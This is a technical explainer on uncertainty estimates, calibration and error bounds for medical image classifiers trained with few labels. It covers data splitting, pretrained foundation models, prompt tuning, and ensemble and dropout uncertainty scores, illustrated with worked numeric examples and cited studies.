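# Uncertainty Estimates and Confidence Bounds for Clinical Image Classifiers Trained with Few Labels

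## What an uncertainty estimate promises and why few labels make it hard to trust

A clinical image classifier is a program that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, to one of a fixed list of diagnoses. Most are neural networks, which developers train on images labelled by experts. The program can also output a score for how uncertain the diagnosis is, and a clinic can use the classifier's diagnosis when the score is low and have a doctor read the remaining images. Whether this is safe depends on what the score means, which is hard to check with the small number of labelled images usually available in medicine.

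### From an image to a probability

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per diagnosis, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the network passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For $K$ diagnoses with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of diagnosis $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

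For one photograph, a skin classifier with three possible diagnoses might produce logits of 2 for melanoma, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a harmless keratosis. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts melanoma, and most papers call the 0.67 its confidence.

This calculation does not measure how familiar the image is. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities. A photograph of a shoe would also get probabilities for skin diagnoses that add up to 1. For this reason, Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026) warn in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, that a high softmax score does not necessarily mean that the answer is reliable or the case is familiar.

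The score can even rise as the input becomes less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between logits grow linearly with the factor, and softmax pushes the top score towards 1. In the skin example, doubling the logits raises melanoma from 0.67 to 0.87, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99995. The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images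 because pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, but it does show that networks don't automatically give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

Training can also make a network overconfident. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower this loss by raising the network's confidence. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, which means its probabilities got worse even though it classified more images correctly. A large network can easily fit a few hundred scans perfectly, so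 networks trained on small clinical datasets probably reach this stage early.

### Three promises

Someone who claims that a classifier "knows when it is unsure" may mean any of three things.

One is calibration, where probabilities match frequencies. If the classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted diagnosis, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

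$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Good ranking requires only that wrong answers get higher uncertainty scores than right ones, whatever the values of those scores. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested this property on neck scans.

An uncertainty estimate can also be a bound on an error rate, such as "of the cases the classifier answers itself, at most 5% are wrong". In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the developer chooses a target error rate and a small allowed probability of missing it, then uses a labelled sample to find a rule for which cases the classifier should answer. The rule meets the target except with that probability.

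A classifier can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the invented table below, two models classify the same ten skin photographs. They give the same diagnoses, eight of which are right, but with different confidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence on each of the 8 right answers | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Confidence on each of the 2 wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 |
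| Share of answers that are right | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Do probabilities match frequencies? | Yes | No |
| Do the wrong answers rank as least sure? | No | Yes |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these images, but using its confidence to decide which ones a doctor should see is no better than choosing at random. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a clinic that refers every image with confidence below 0.97 to a doctor catches both mistakes.

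These photographs don't support a useful error bound for either model. Suppose the clinic had fixed the 0.97 threshold for Model B before seeing any labels. Model B accepts eight cases and gets all eight right, but a model with a true error rate of 31% would still get eight in a row right about one time in twenty. The clinic can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that Model B's error rate on accepted cases is below about 31%.

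Repairing calibration doesn't repair ranking either. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number fitted on held-out cases. Across three networks on CIFAR-100 it consistently improved calibration but left the distance to an ideal ranking of errors largely unchanged. An adjustment that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale keeps cases in the same order, and it can't separate Model A's ten identical scores. (With three or more diagnoses temperature scaling can swap some cases, but the effect is small.)

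### "Coverage" and "confidence bound"

A classifier can also satisfy a strict error bound by referring almost everyone, so the bound means little without the share of cases that the classifier answers itself. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* calls that share "coverage", as does most work on referral. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) follows a different usage from elsewhere in statistics, where coverage is the probability that a set of predicted outcomes contains the true one. So "90% coverage" can mean that the classifier handles nine patients in ten without a doctor, or that nine in ten of its lists of possible diagnoses include the right one. Calling the first "acceptance rate" and the second "set coverage" distinguishes workload from correctness.

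"Confidence bound" causes similar trouble, because a doctor may take it to mean a range around one patient's probability. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates the risk of death or severe disability within six months at 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval describes how much this person's estimate might have changed if the developers had collected a different sample of the same size. It is better called an uncertainty interval, and it doesn't measure how often the calculator is wrong.

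The other meaning is a limit on the error rate of the whole system, like the 31% above. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes such limits for accepted images from the number of accepted calibration cases and the number of errors among them, using a standard method called Clopper–Pearson. Its guarantee is about the error rate across a population, and it holds if calibration cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population and the developers fixed the model and the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. When the system accepts a patient's scan under a 5% bound, her own chance of a wrong diagnosis may be higher or lower than 5%, because her image may be much murkier or clearer than average.

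### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

A classifier may give melanoma and mole a probability of 0.5 each for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is best. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who doesn't know Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary can remove only the uncertainty about the word.

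Uncertainty about a mole is aleatoric when some competent dermatologists would call it malignant and others benign because the photograph supports both readings. Uncertainty about a melanoma under a fingernail is epistemic when the classifier trained only on lesions of the back and arms, even though a specialist might find the image clear. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) classes noise, low contrast, unclear tissue borders and disagreement between observers as the usual clinical causes of aleatoric uncertainty, and small datasets, rare conditions and changes of scanner or institution as those of epistemic uncertainty. A biopsy might settle the ambiguous mole, but more photographs won't, whereas labelled fingernail cases would help the classifier with the melanoma.

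Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on which data is added, although textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where labels are coin flips, but the question concerns another region, where one hidden fact determines the label. A single example from the second region reveals that fact, while further examples from the first give no information about it. The fingernail case has the same structure if nothing about backs and arms carries over to nails, and another thousand labels for backs and arms would then not reduce the uncertainty about nails.

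Clinical evidence supports this, though it comes from models that use patient and ultrasound measurements instead of raw images. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then compared their estimates for the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the modelling method, measurement definitions and source hospital varied too, the average span was 0.39 even with 10,000. Average performance, including calibration, hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model may still give an individual patient a very different estimate from another reasonable model.

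### When the patients change

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases used to develop a classifier and those it is used on in practice. The scanner may be newer, the patients older, or the disease rarer or of another type. A change in disease frequency alone can spoil calibration. For example, suppose a classifier is calibrated at a specialist clinic where half of the lesions are malignant, and it gives one image a 0.8 probability of malignancy, which is odds of 4:1. If it is then used in a screening programme where 4% of lesions are malignant and each disease looks the same as before, the starting odds fall from 1:1 to 1:24. The odds for that image fall to 4:24, so the correct probability is about 14%. Rabanser and Papernot note that ranking typically degrades under shift along with calibration. An error bound is also no longer guaranteed to hold, since it assumes that old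 and new cases come from the same population.

### Why labels are scarce, and where it hurts

Labelling a lung nodule takes a radiologist and sometimes a biopsy, so medical datasets tend to have far fewer labels than collections of everyday photographs. *A Comparative Study of Confidence Calibration in Deep Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares ImageNet, a general photograph collection with more than one million labelled pictures, with the National Lung Screening Trial, one of the largest lung cancer datasets, which has high-quality labels for around 5,000 patients. Many lung datasets label only the whole scan, without marking the suspicious nodule. Disease is also rare among the people screened. Of more than 23,000 participants in the trial's CT arm, only about 1,000, or 4%, had lung cancer. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that physicians may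 diagnose the same image differently, so a recorded label depends partly on who read the image. Paying several experts to read each image reveals these disagreements but uses up the labelling budget faster.

A shortage of labels first causes problems in fitting the model. Riley and colleagues simulated developing models on samples of 50 to 5,000 people. In the smaller samples, the plausible risks for one person often ranged from 0 to 1.

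Having few labels also makes it harder to adjust the model's confidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a study from outside medicine, trained a classifier on shrinking subsets of its data and held back part of each subset to fit the temperatures that adjust confidence. At 5% of the data, that part was 14 items. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, didn't fall steadily as the data grew. It was 9.6% with a tenth of the data and 4.1% with a fifth, and such differences were about as large as those between repeated runs.

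Recalibrating a model on disputed labels can make its calibration worse. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated three clusters of cases, including one where annotators would split 70 to 30. A majority vote records the 70% answer every time, so the disagreement is lost from the data. Temperature scaling fitted to those votes cut calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the votes, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual split. A developer with only the voted labels would have seen an improvement, and more voted labels would not have corrected the mistake.

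Checking that the adjustment worked also takes labels, and a small dataset may run out of them soonest at this step. If $m$ accepted cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$. This gives the 31% bound for eight cases, and getting below 5% takes 59 error-free cases. Rare diseases require labelling even more patients. At a frequency of 4%, 200 labelled screening scans contain about eight cancers, so a classifier that finds all eight could still miss nearly a third of cancers overall. Collecting 59 cancers would mean labelling roughly 1,475 patients, and the developers could not also use their scans to train the model or adjust its confidence.

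## Dividing a small labelled set and choosing a model to start from

Suppose a clinic has labelled images from 1,000 patients, one image each, and 200 of the patients have the disease. It needs some of these labels to train a classifier, some to calibrate the classifier's probabilities and set a referral threshold, and some to test the result. One reasonable division is 600, 200 and 200, with 20% diseased in each part.

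| Part | Patients | With disease | Purpose | Off limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 600 | 120 | Fitting the model, choosing its settings, deciding when to stop training | Setting thresholds, reporting error rates |
| Calibration | 200 | 40 | Adjusting probabilities, setting the referral threshold, building prediction sets | Fitting the model |
| Final test | 200 | 40 | Measuring the finished system once | Any choice at all |

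Training images can't be used as the calibration set. A network may get 599 of its 600 training images right at an average confidence of 0.99, which looks like near-perfect calibration, and then get only 85% of new patients right at a similar confidence. The test patients are useful only if no earlier choice depended on them. The clinic fixes the model, its calibration and its threshold (together, a frozen policy) before evaluating the policy on the test patients. If it changes the threshold after seeing the result, it needs new test patients. The calibration set may also need to be split, because cases used to develop an uncertainty score are no longer a fair sample for certifying a threshold on that score.

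Forty diseased test patients give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the classifier finds. If it finds 36 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 97%. Doubling the test part would narrow this to roughly 81% to 96% but take away a third of the training patients. Shrinking the calibration part instead is risky. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that 100 to 200 calibration labels were enough in most cases for models that answer questions about medical images. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025), almost a fifth of calibration sets of 10 cases gave a set coverage below 85%, a shortfall that disappeared at 200 cases.

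Studies that report training with very few labels may not count the labels used for calibration. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, tested eight image models on six collections of tissue tiles (small squares cut from microscope slides), using 1% to 100% of the training labels. At 1%, a collection of bowel polyps had 18 training tiles, but Koyun still fitted the temperature on 326 validation tiles. On a separate collection from five hospitals, Koyun also tried cutting the validation labels in proportion, which left 30 tiles. In 47% of the settings, the fitted temperature then reached the limit of the search range.

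### Splitting by patient and by disease

If some patients have several images, all the images of one patient must go into the same part. Otherwise the network can recognise a pacemaker or an unusual ribcage from training and repeat the answer it learned. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) divided about 215,000 chest X-rays so that no patient was in more than one part.

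When patients appear in both the training and test sets, the model's uncertainty estimates look better than they would on new patients, and so does its accuracy. Suppose a test set has 200 images, 60 of them from patients who also appear in training. On the 140 images from new patients, the model is right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 90%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. On the other 60, it is always right, with an average confidence of 95%. Over the whole test set, its accuracy is 86% and its average confidence is 91.5%, so it seems overconfident by only 5.5 points.

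Splitting at random can also leave the parts with different shares of diseased patients. In the 1,000-patient example, a random part of 200 would usually contain 30 to 50 diseased patients, or 15% to 25%. Stratifying prevents this by dividing the diseased and healthy patients separately, so that each part has 20% diseased patients, though the share among the clinic's future patients may still differ.

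Grouping by patient and stratifying by disease can conflict when there are few patients or slides. In Koyun's five-hospital collection, each hospital contributed only about ten slides, and most tumour tiles came from two or three of them. Keeping slides whole produced subsets with 0.1% to 83% tumour, and in one hospital the share went from 5.8% in training to 81% in testing. Koyun instead split individual tiles and fixed the tumour share at 50%, accepted that tiles from one slide would appear in both training and test data, and treated the within-hospital results as an upper bound. The tests that trained on one hospital and tested on another had no such overlap. A clinic in the same position is better off collecting more patients than cutting more tiles, since a thousand tiles from ten slides are much closer to ten cases than to a thousand.

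### Cross-validation and less obvious leaks

If the clinic cannot set aside 200 patients for calibration, it can use cross-validation, in which each patient outside the test set is used for both training and checking. The clinic keeps its 200 test patients apart and divides the other 800 into five groups of 160. It trains a model on four groups, records the predictions for the fifth, and repeats this until it has predictions for every group. Each patient's prediction then comes from a model that was not trained on that patient. The clinic can fit a temperature to all 800 predictions, which include 160 for diseased patients, compared with 40 in a calibration set of 200.

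These predictions come from five different models, but the clinic will use a sixth, trained on all 800. The five models also share most of their training patients, so their errors are not independent. An error bound that assumes one fixed model and independent cases therefore does not apply directly. If the clinic uses the same five groups to choose between many settings, the chosen setting's score will also be too optimistic. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the selection inside each set of four groups, which multiplies the computing but uses no extra labels.

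Choosing a threshold on the test data causes the same kind of optimistic bias. Suppose ten unrelated referral rules each accept 100 test cases and each has a true error rate of 10%. Chance moves each observed rate by about 3 points, so the best of the ten will on average have an observed error rate of about 5%. Ten thresholds on one score share most of their accepted cases, so the effect is smaller, but it always favours the developer. Koyun's software avoids a version of this mistake by leaving the temperature undefined, instead of fitting it on the test set, when the user supplies no validation data.

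Pretraining can also leak test data. If the test set includes public images, a model that someone else pretrained on millions of public images may have been trained on some of the same ones, even if without their labels. Unpublished images from the clinic make a safer test set.

### How much of the network to train

Most clinics with only 600 images would start from a network that a laboratory has pretrained on a much larger collection, rather than train one from scratch. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict labels, such as the 21,000 categories of the ImageNet-21k photographs. In self-supervised pretraining, it learns from unlabelled images by solving a task made from the images themselves, such as filling in a hidden patch. Developers call a large pretrained network that others adapt to many tasks a foundation model.

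A linear probe takes the least computation of any adaptation method because it freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new last layer. UNI, a pathology foundation model, has 307 million parameters and turns each image into 1,024 numbers. To separate disease from no disease, the probe learns one weight for each number plus a constant, or 1,025 values in all.

A probe can still become overconfident. With 600 images and 1,024 numbers per image, some weighted sum can almost always separate the diseased from the healthy training images perfectly, even if the labels are random. Training then keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes the confidence towards 1. Developers prevent this with a penalty on large weights. In its common form, training minimises

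$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $\ell_i$ is the loss on training image $i$, and the developer chooses $C$. The sum grows with the number of images and the penalty does not. If $C$ stays the same, a small training set therefore leaves the penalty in charge, the weights stay small, and the probabilities stay close together.

This fits Koyun's results with $C$ fixed at 1, where the probes were underconfident in 252 of 288 combinations of model, collection and number of labels. One model trained on 682 breast-tissue tiles in 18 classes had an expected calibration error (ECE), the measure of calibration most papers use, of 46.5%, although it ranked the classes almost perfectly. Temperature scaling cut the error to 2.0%. Overconfidence appeared mainly when probes were trained on at least 65,000 tiles from the largest collection,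 or on only 18 or 92 polyp tiles. With so few polyp tiles, the probe gave nearly every image the same diagnosis, even with stratified sampling.

Full fine-tuning updates every layer. This lets the network adapt to details that its pretraining missed, but also lets it memorise a small training set and then grow more confident, as Guo and colleagues observed on everyday photographs. Hauke and colleagues fine-tuned a network of 21 million parameters on ten training sets, from about 138 chest X-rays to 137,593. At every size, the loss on held-out patients reached its minimum early, usually after 20 to 30 passes through the data, and then rose for the rest of the 150 passes, so even the largest set did not prevent overfitting. Stopping early helps, but choosing when to stop requires held-out patients, and in the 1,000-patient example they should come from the 600.

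### What medical pretraining does for calibration

Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, compared networks of the same design that differed in their pretraining. They trained only a linear probe on each of nine datasets of retinal photographs, tissue images and chest X-rays, partly because fitting fewer parameters lowers the risk of overfitting and overconfidence, and partly because some laboratories release only a medical model's outputs and withhold its weights for privacy.

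Before any recalibration, a network pretrained on the same type of image had the lowest ECE on seven of the nine datasets. BioMedCLIP, pretrained on 15 million captioned biomedical images, had the lowest on the other two. The network pretrained on ImageNet with supervision was poorly calibrated on almost every dataset. DINOv2, pretrained without labels on 142 million general images, had a lower ECE than the ImageNet network on eight datasets, though the difference was negligible on one of them. Self-supervision on a large collection may therefore account for part of the medical models' advantage, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the amount of data.

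The table gives the ECE in percent for the ImageNet network and for one medical network per dataset, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after | Medical network | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDRiD (retina) | 11.5 | 7.5 | RETFound-MAE | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| CRC100K (bowel tissue) | 19.9 | 8.2 | CTransPath | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| POLCOVID (chest X-ray) | 22.4 | 10.0 | Rad-DINO | 3.4 | 2.5 |
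| COVID-Rad (chest X-ray) | 7.9 | 7.7 | Rad-DINO | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| TCGA-Lymph (tumour tissue) | 5.5 | 3.2 | UNI | 7.0 | 2.2 |

Huang and Razavian conclude that recalibration does not close the gap between a good and a poor starting model. On most datasets, the ImageNet network was still worse calibrated after temperature scaling than the medical network was before it. The medical advantage did not hold for UNI on TCGA-Lymph, and they suggest that a mismatch between UNI's pretraining images and that dataset may be the reason. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct diagnosis, was no more dependable and raised CTransPath's ECE on bowel tissue from 3.0% to 12.9%.

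There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. First, temperature scaling can't change which diagnosis ranks first, but DINOv2's accuracy on IDRiD fell from 81% to 73% in the temperature-scaled version. The probes before and after scaling must therefore have differed in more than the temperature, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration. Second, on the smallest datasets, IDRiD and another retinal collection with only about 330 training images each, RETFound-MAE had the lowest ECE but also the worst Brier score (the average squared gap between the probabilities and the truth). Its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its probabilities were less informative to a doctor than those of the other models.

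Koyun saw an extreme case of this on breast tissue with 33 training tiles. CLIP, a general model with no special medical training, ranked last of eight at telling the classes apart and first on calibration after temperature scaling. It put 92% of the test images in one class. A clinic that picks its starting model by ECE alone could choose a classifier like this one.

### Few-shot prompt tuning

CLIP and BioMedCLIP are vision-language models. They convert an image and a short text, such as a description of an X-ray with pneumonia, into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. To classify an image, the model compares it with one text per diagnosis, multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies softmax. This requires no labelled images from the clinic. Prompt tuning improves the texts by replacing every word except the diagnosis with numbers learned from a few labelled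 images, without changing the model's weights.

Untuned medical models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (Basu, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) tested two on the same set of COVID-19 X-rays. BioMedCLIP was 84% accurate with an average confidence of 95%, while MedCLIP was 79% accurate with an average confidence of 50%. Prompt tuning with eight labelled images per class made the models more accurate but increased their calibration error, and about 22% of the wrong answers had a confidence between 90% and 100%.

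In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,638 experiments on this kind of model, using eight starting models and 16 labelled images per class. They report that medical models were generally better calibrated than general CLIP models. MedCLIP was a clear exception, with an ECE of 24% on chest X-rays after ordinary prompt tuning, compared with 8% for BioMedCLIP. Both had medical pretraining, but BioMedCLIP's covered far more images and topics. On retinal photographs, the four medical models were only slightly better calibrated than the four general ones, with an average ECE of 4.4% against 4.6%. PLIP and QuiltNet had the lowest ECE on these photographs despite being pretrained on pathology slides, so a close match between pretraining and task can't fully explain good calibration.

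Sharifdeen and colleagues found that models were underconfident on retinal images, whereas Basu and colleagues had warned of overconfidence. The images may explain the difference, since Basu and colleagues tested X-rays and pathology images but no retinal ones. On retinal photographs, the logit of the correct class was often only slightly above the others. Sharifdeen and colleagues added a training term that rewards a larger gap and penalises gaps that vary widely in size, and this gave the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings. In the other two, both pathology settings, the models were already overconfident and the term worsened their calibration, in one case raising ECE from 7.0% to 9.9%.

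The choice of tuning method mattered more than the choice between a medical and a general model. Across four retinal datasets, three prompt-tuning methods had ECEs of about 3.5% to 4.8%, while PromptSRC had about 11.5% despite good accuracy and ProGrad about 23%. ECE also varied with the random seed used for tuning. Across three seeds, its standard deviation on retinal images was 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP and 2.5 for MedCLIP. Calibration methods that did well on one dataset did not reliably do well on data from other sources. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods on both, and the average correlation between the rankings across 30 such comparisons was slightly below zero.

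In the 1,000-patient example, 16 images per class would use only 32 of the 600 training patients. Prompt tuning makes more sense for a clinic with perhaps 300 labels in total, which could then spend most of them on calibration and testing. (Some methods for building prediction sets also reuse the few-shot labels.)

### Do fewer training labels make calibration worse?

Accuracy usually falls as the training set shrinks, but calibration may get worse, stay the same or improve, depending on the training method, the dataset and how calibration is measured.

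Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to test this on medical images in *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification*. They trained networks on 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 retinal photographs or tissue images, always testing on the same 2,000. Some networks started from random weights and others from ImageNet weights. A third group started from ImageNet weights and also had to predict how many quarter turns each training image had been rotated, a self-supervised task that needs no diagnosis. Accuracy rose clearly with more images. They did not conclude that calibration also improved with more images, but they found that the rotation task improved calibration at similar or better accuracy.

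That benefit may be smaller where labels are scarcest. Sambyal and colleagues report it for retinal training sets of every size. In their supplementary comparison of the largest network, however, the calibration results of the three groups overlapped at 500 and 1,000 images and separated only in larger training sets. They found no definite trend on a set of just 317 chest X-rays. On the retinal images, ImageNet pretraining generally improved calibration as measured by the Brier score, but results were mixed when measured by ECE.

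Koyun's experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the number of labels, and they found that more labels can improve or worsen calibration. On a lung-tissue collection, with UNI as the frozen network, going from 7 training tiles to 483 raised the linear probe's ECE from 21% to 31%. When Koyun replaced the probe with a small network of one hidden layer, the same increase in labels lowered ECE from 14% to 9%. The images and the frozen model were identical, so the direction of the effect depended on the part trained on top. More training labels also nearly always improved the probe's calibration at another hospital when it transferred well there, but usually worsened it when the probe transferred badly.

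*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, the text-classification study that found no steady trend in calibration error, had a similar result for a simple word-counting classifier. The classifier's ECE rose from 12.3% with a twentieth of the data to 15.9% with all of it.

Some of the strongest evidence that fewer labels do hurt comes from semi-supervised training, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled images, then trains on its most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. *CaliMatch* (2025) describes how an overconfident model accepts wrong pseudo-labels, trains on them and makes its own errors worse.

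Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *CalibrateMix*, measured this on everyday photographs with FixMatch, a widely used method. With 100 classes, ECE was 36% with 4 labels per class, 21% with 25 and 16% with 100. Predictions above 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time, and more than 13% of the pseudo-labels were still wrong late in training. On STL-10, which has ten classes, ECE fell from 33% with 4 labels per class to 4% with 100. On photographs of house numbers, an easy task, it was about 1% with either 4 or 100 labels per class. Unlabelled images can also lower ECE a great deal. On STL-10, a network trained only on labelled images had an ECE of 24%, compared with the 4% that FixMatch reached with 100 labels per class.

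There are remedies, though most of this evidence is not medical. Rahman and colleagues blended easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones. This cut ECE from 21% to 13% in the 100-class test with 25 labels per class. For 3D medical scans, *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) proposes using a pseudo-label only where confidence is high and a separate measure of uncertainty is low.

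The clinic with 1,000 patients therefore can't infer from its 600 training images whether its model will be overconfident or underconfident. It can reasonably start with a frozen foundation model pretrained on the same kind of image and choose the penalty on the last layer by cross-validation within the 600. If it has several candidate models, it should compare their accuracy and Brier scores as well as ECE in the same cross-validation, and keep the 200 calibration patients for the model it picks.

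## Computing an uncertainty score and testing whether it ranks errors

A clinic needs an uncertainty score for each image to choose which ones to refer. The simplest scores come from the softmax probabilities. Others measure how much the answers vary across several runs of one model or across several models. A clinic can compute any of these scores without new labels, but it needs labelled cases to test whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones.

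### Scores from one set of probabilities

The most common score uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the model's confidence in its own diagnosis. Subtracting it from 1 gives a number that rises with uncertainty:

$$u = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

For the skin photograph with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.33. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, this would be the chance that its diagnosis is wrong, and no other score could rank errors better. Other scores can do better only because real networks' probabilities are imperfect.

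Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ diagnoses are equally likely. The skin photograph has an entropy of 0.83, out of a possible 1.10.

With two possible diagnoses, the softmax score and entropy always rank images in the same order, but with three or more their rankings can differ. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a softmax score of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. An image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 has a lower softmax score, 0.45, but a higher entropy, 1.00. If the probabilities are roughly right, the model is more likely to be wrong about the first image, so a clinic that mainly wants to avoid wrong diagnoses should refer that image first.

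### Varying the network or the image

Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units off each time. If run $t$ gives probabilities $p_t$, the final prediction is their average:

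$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The uncertainty score is usually the entropy of this average or the standard deviation of the $T$ predictions.

In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) tried 10 to 100 runs per patient on a network that predicts features of brain tumours from MRI scans. The average uncertainty levelled off after about 20 to 30 runs. Raising the share of units that dropout switches off from 20% towards 60% raised the uncertainty roughly in proportion, and the higher rates generally made calibration worse. The score therefore depends partly on the dropout rate the developer picks, so a clinic can't compare scores between networks with different rates.

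Test-time augmentation varies the image instead. The clinic makes several slightly altered copies, for example by rotating the image a few degrees or changing its brightness, and averages the model's predictions across them. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of outlining structures in images, describes the two methods as complementary, because dropout tests sensitivity to the network's weights and augmentation tests sensitivity to changes that shouldn't affect the answer. Someone has to choose those changes to suit the type of image, since a flip that is harmless for a photograph of a mole puts the heart on the wrong side in a chest X-ray.

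A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, often five, trained separately on the same task. Developers had long used ensembles to raise accuracy, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed also using them to estimate uncertainty. The five networks in the brain tumour study had the same design and training patients. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights, the order of the training images and the random alterations to them. An ensemble like this needs no more labels than a single network, since every member can train on all 600 of the clinic's training patients, but it takes five times as much training.

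### Splitting entropy into ambiguity and disagreement

Two images can get the same average prediction from an ensemble for different reasons. Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that a mole is malignant. For one image, all five are unsure. For the other, three are fairly certain that the mole is malignant and two are almost certain that it is not.

| | Members agree | Members split |
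| --- | --- | --- |
| Five probabilities of malignancy | 0.53, 0.54, 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Average probability | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the average (total) | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.688 | 0.242 |
| Difference (mutual information) | 0.0004 | 0.447 |

The last three rows follow from a formula that splits the total entropy of $M$ members into two parts:

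$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is high when each member spreads its predicted probability across classes, and researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is high when the members' predictions differ from one another, and they usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The same formula works for Monte Carlo dropout, with the $T$ runs in place of the members.

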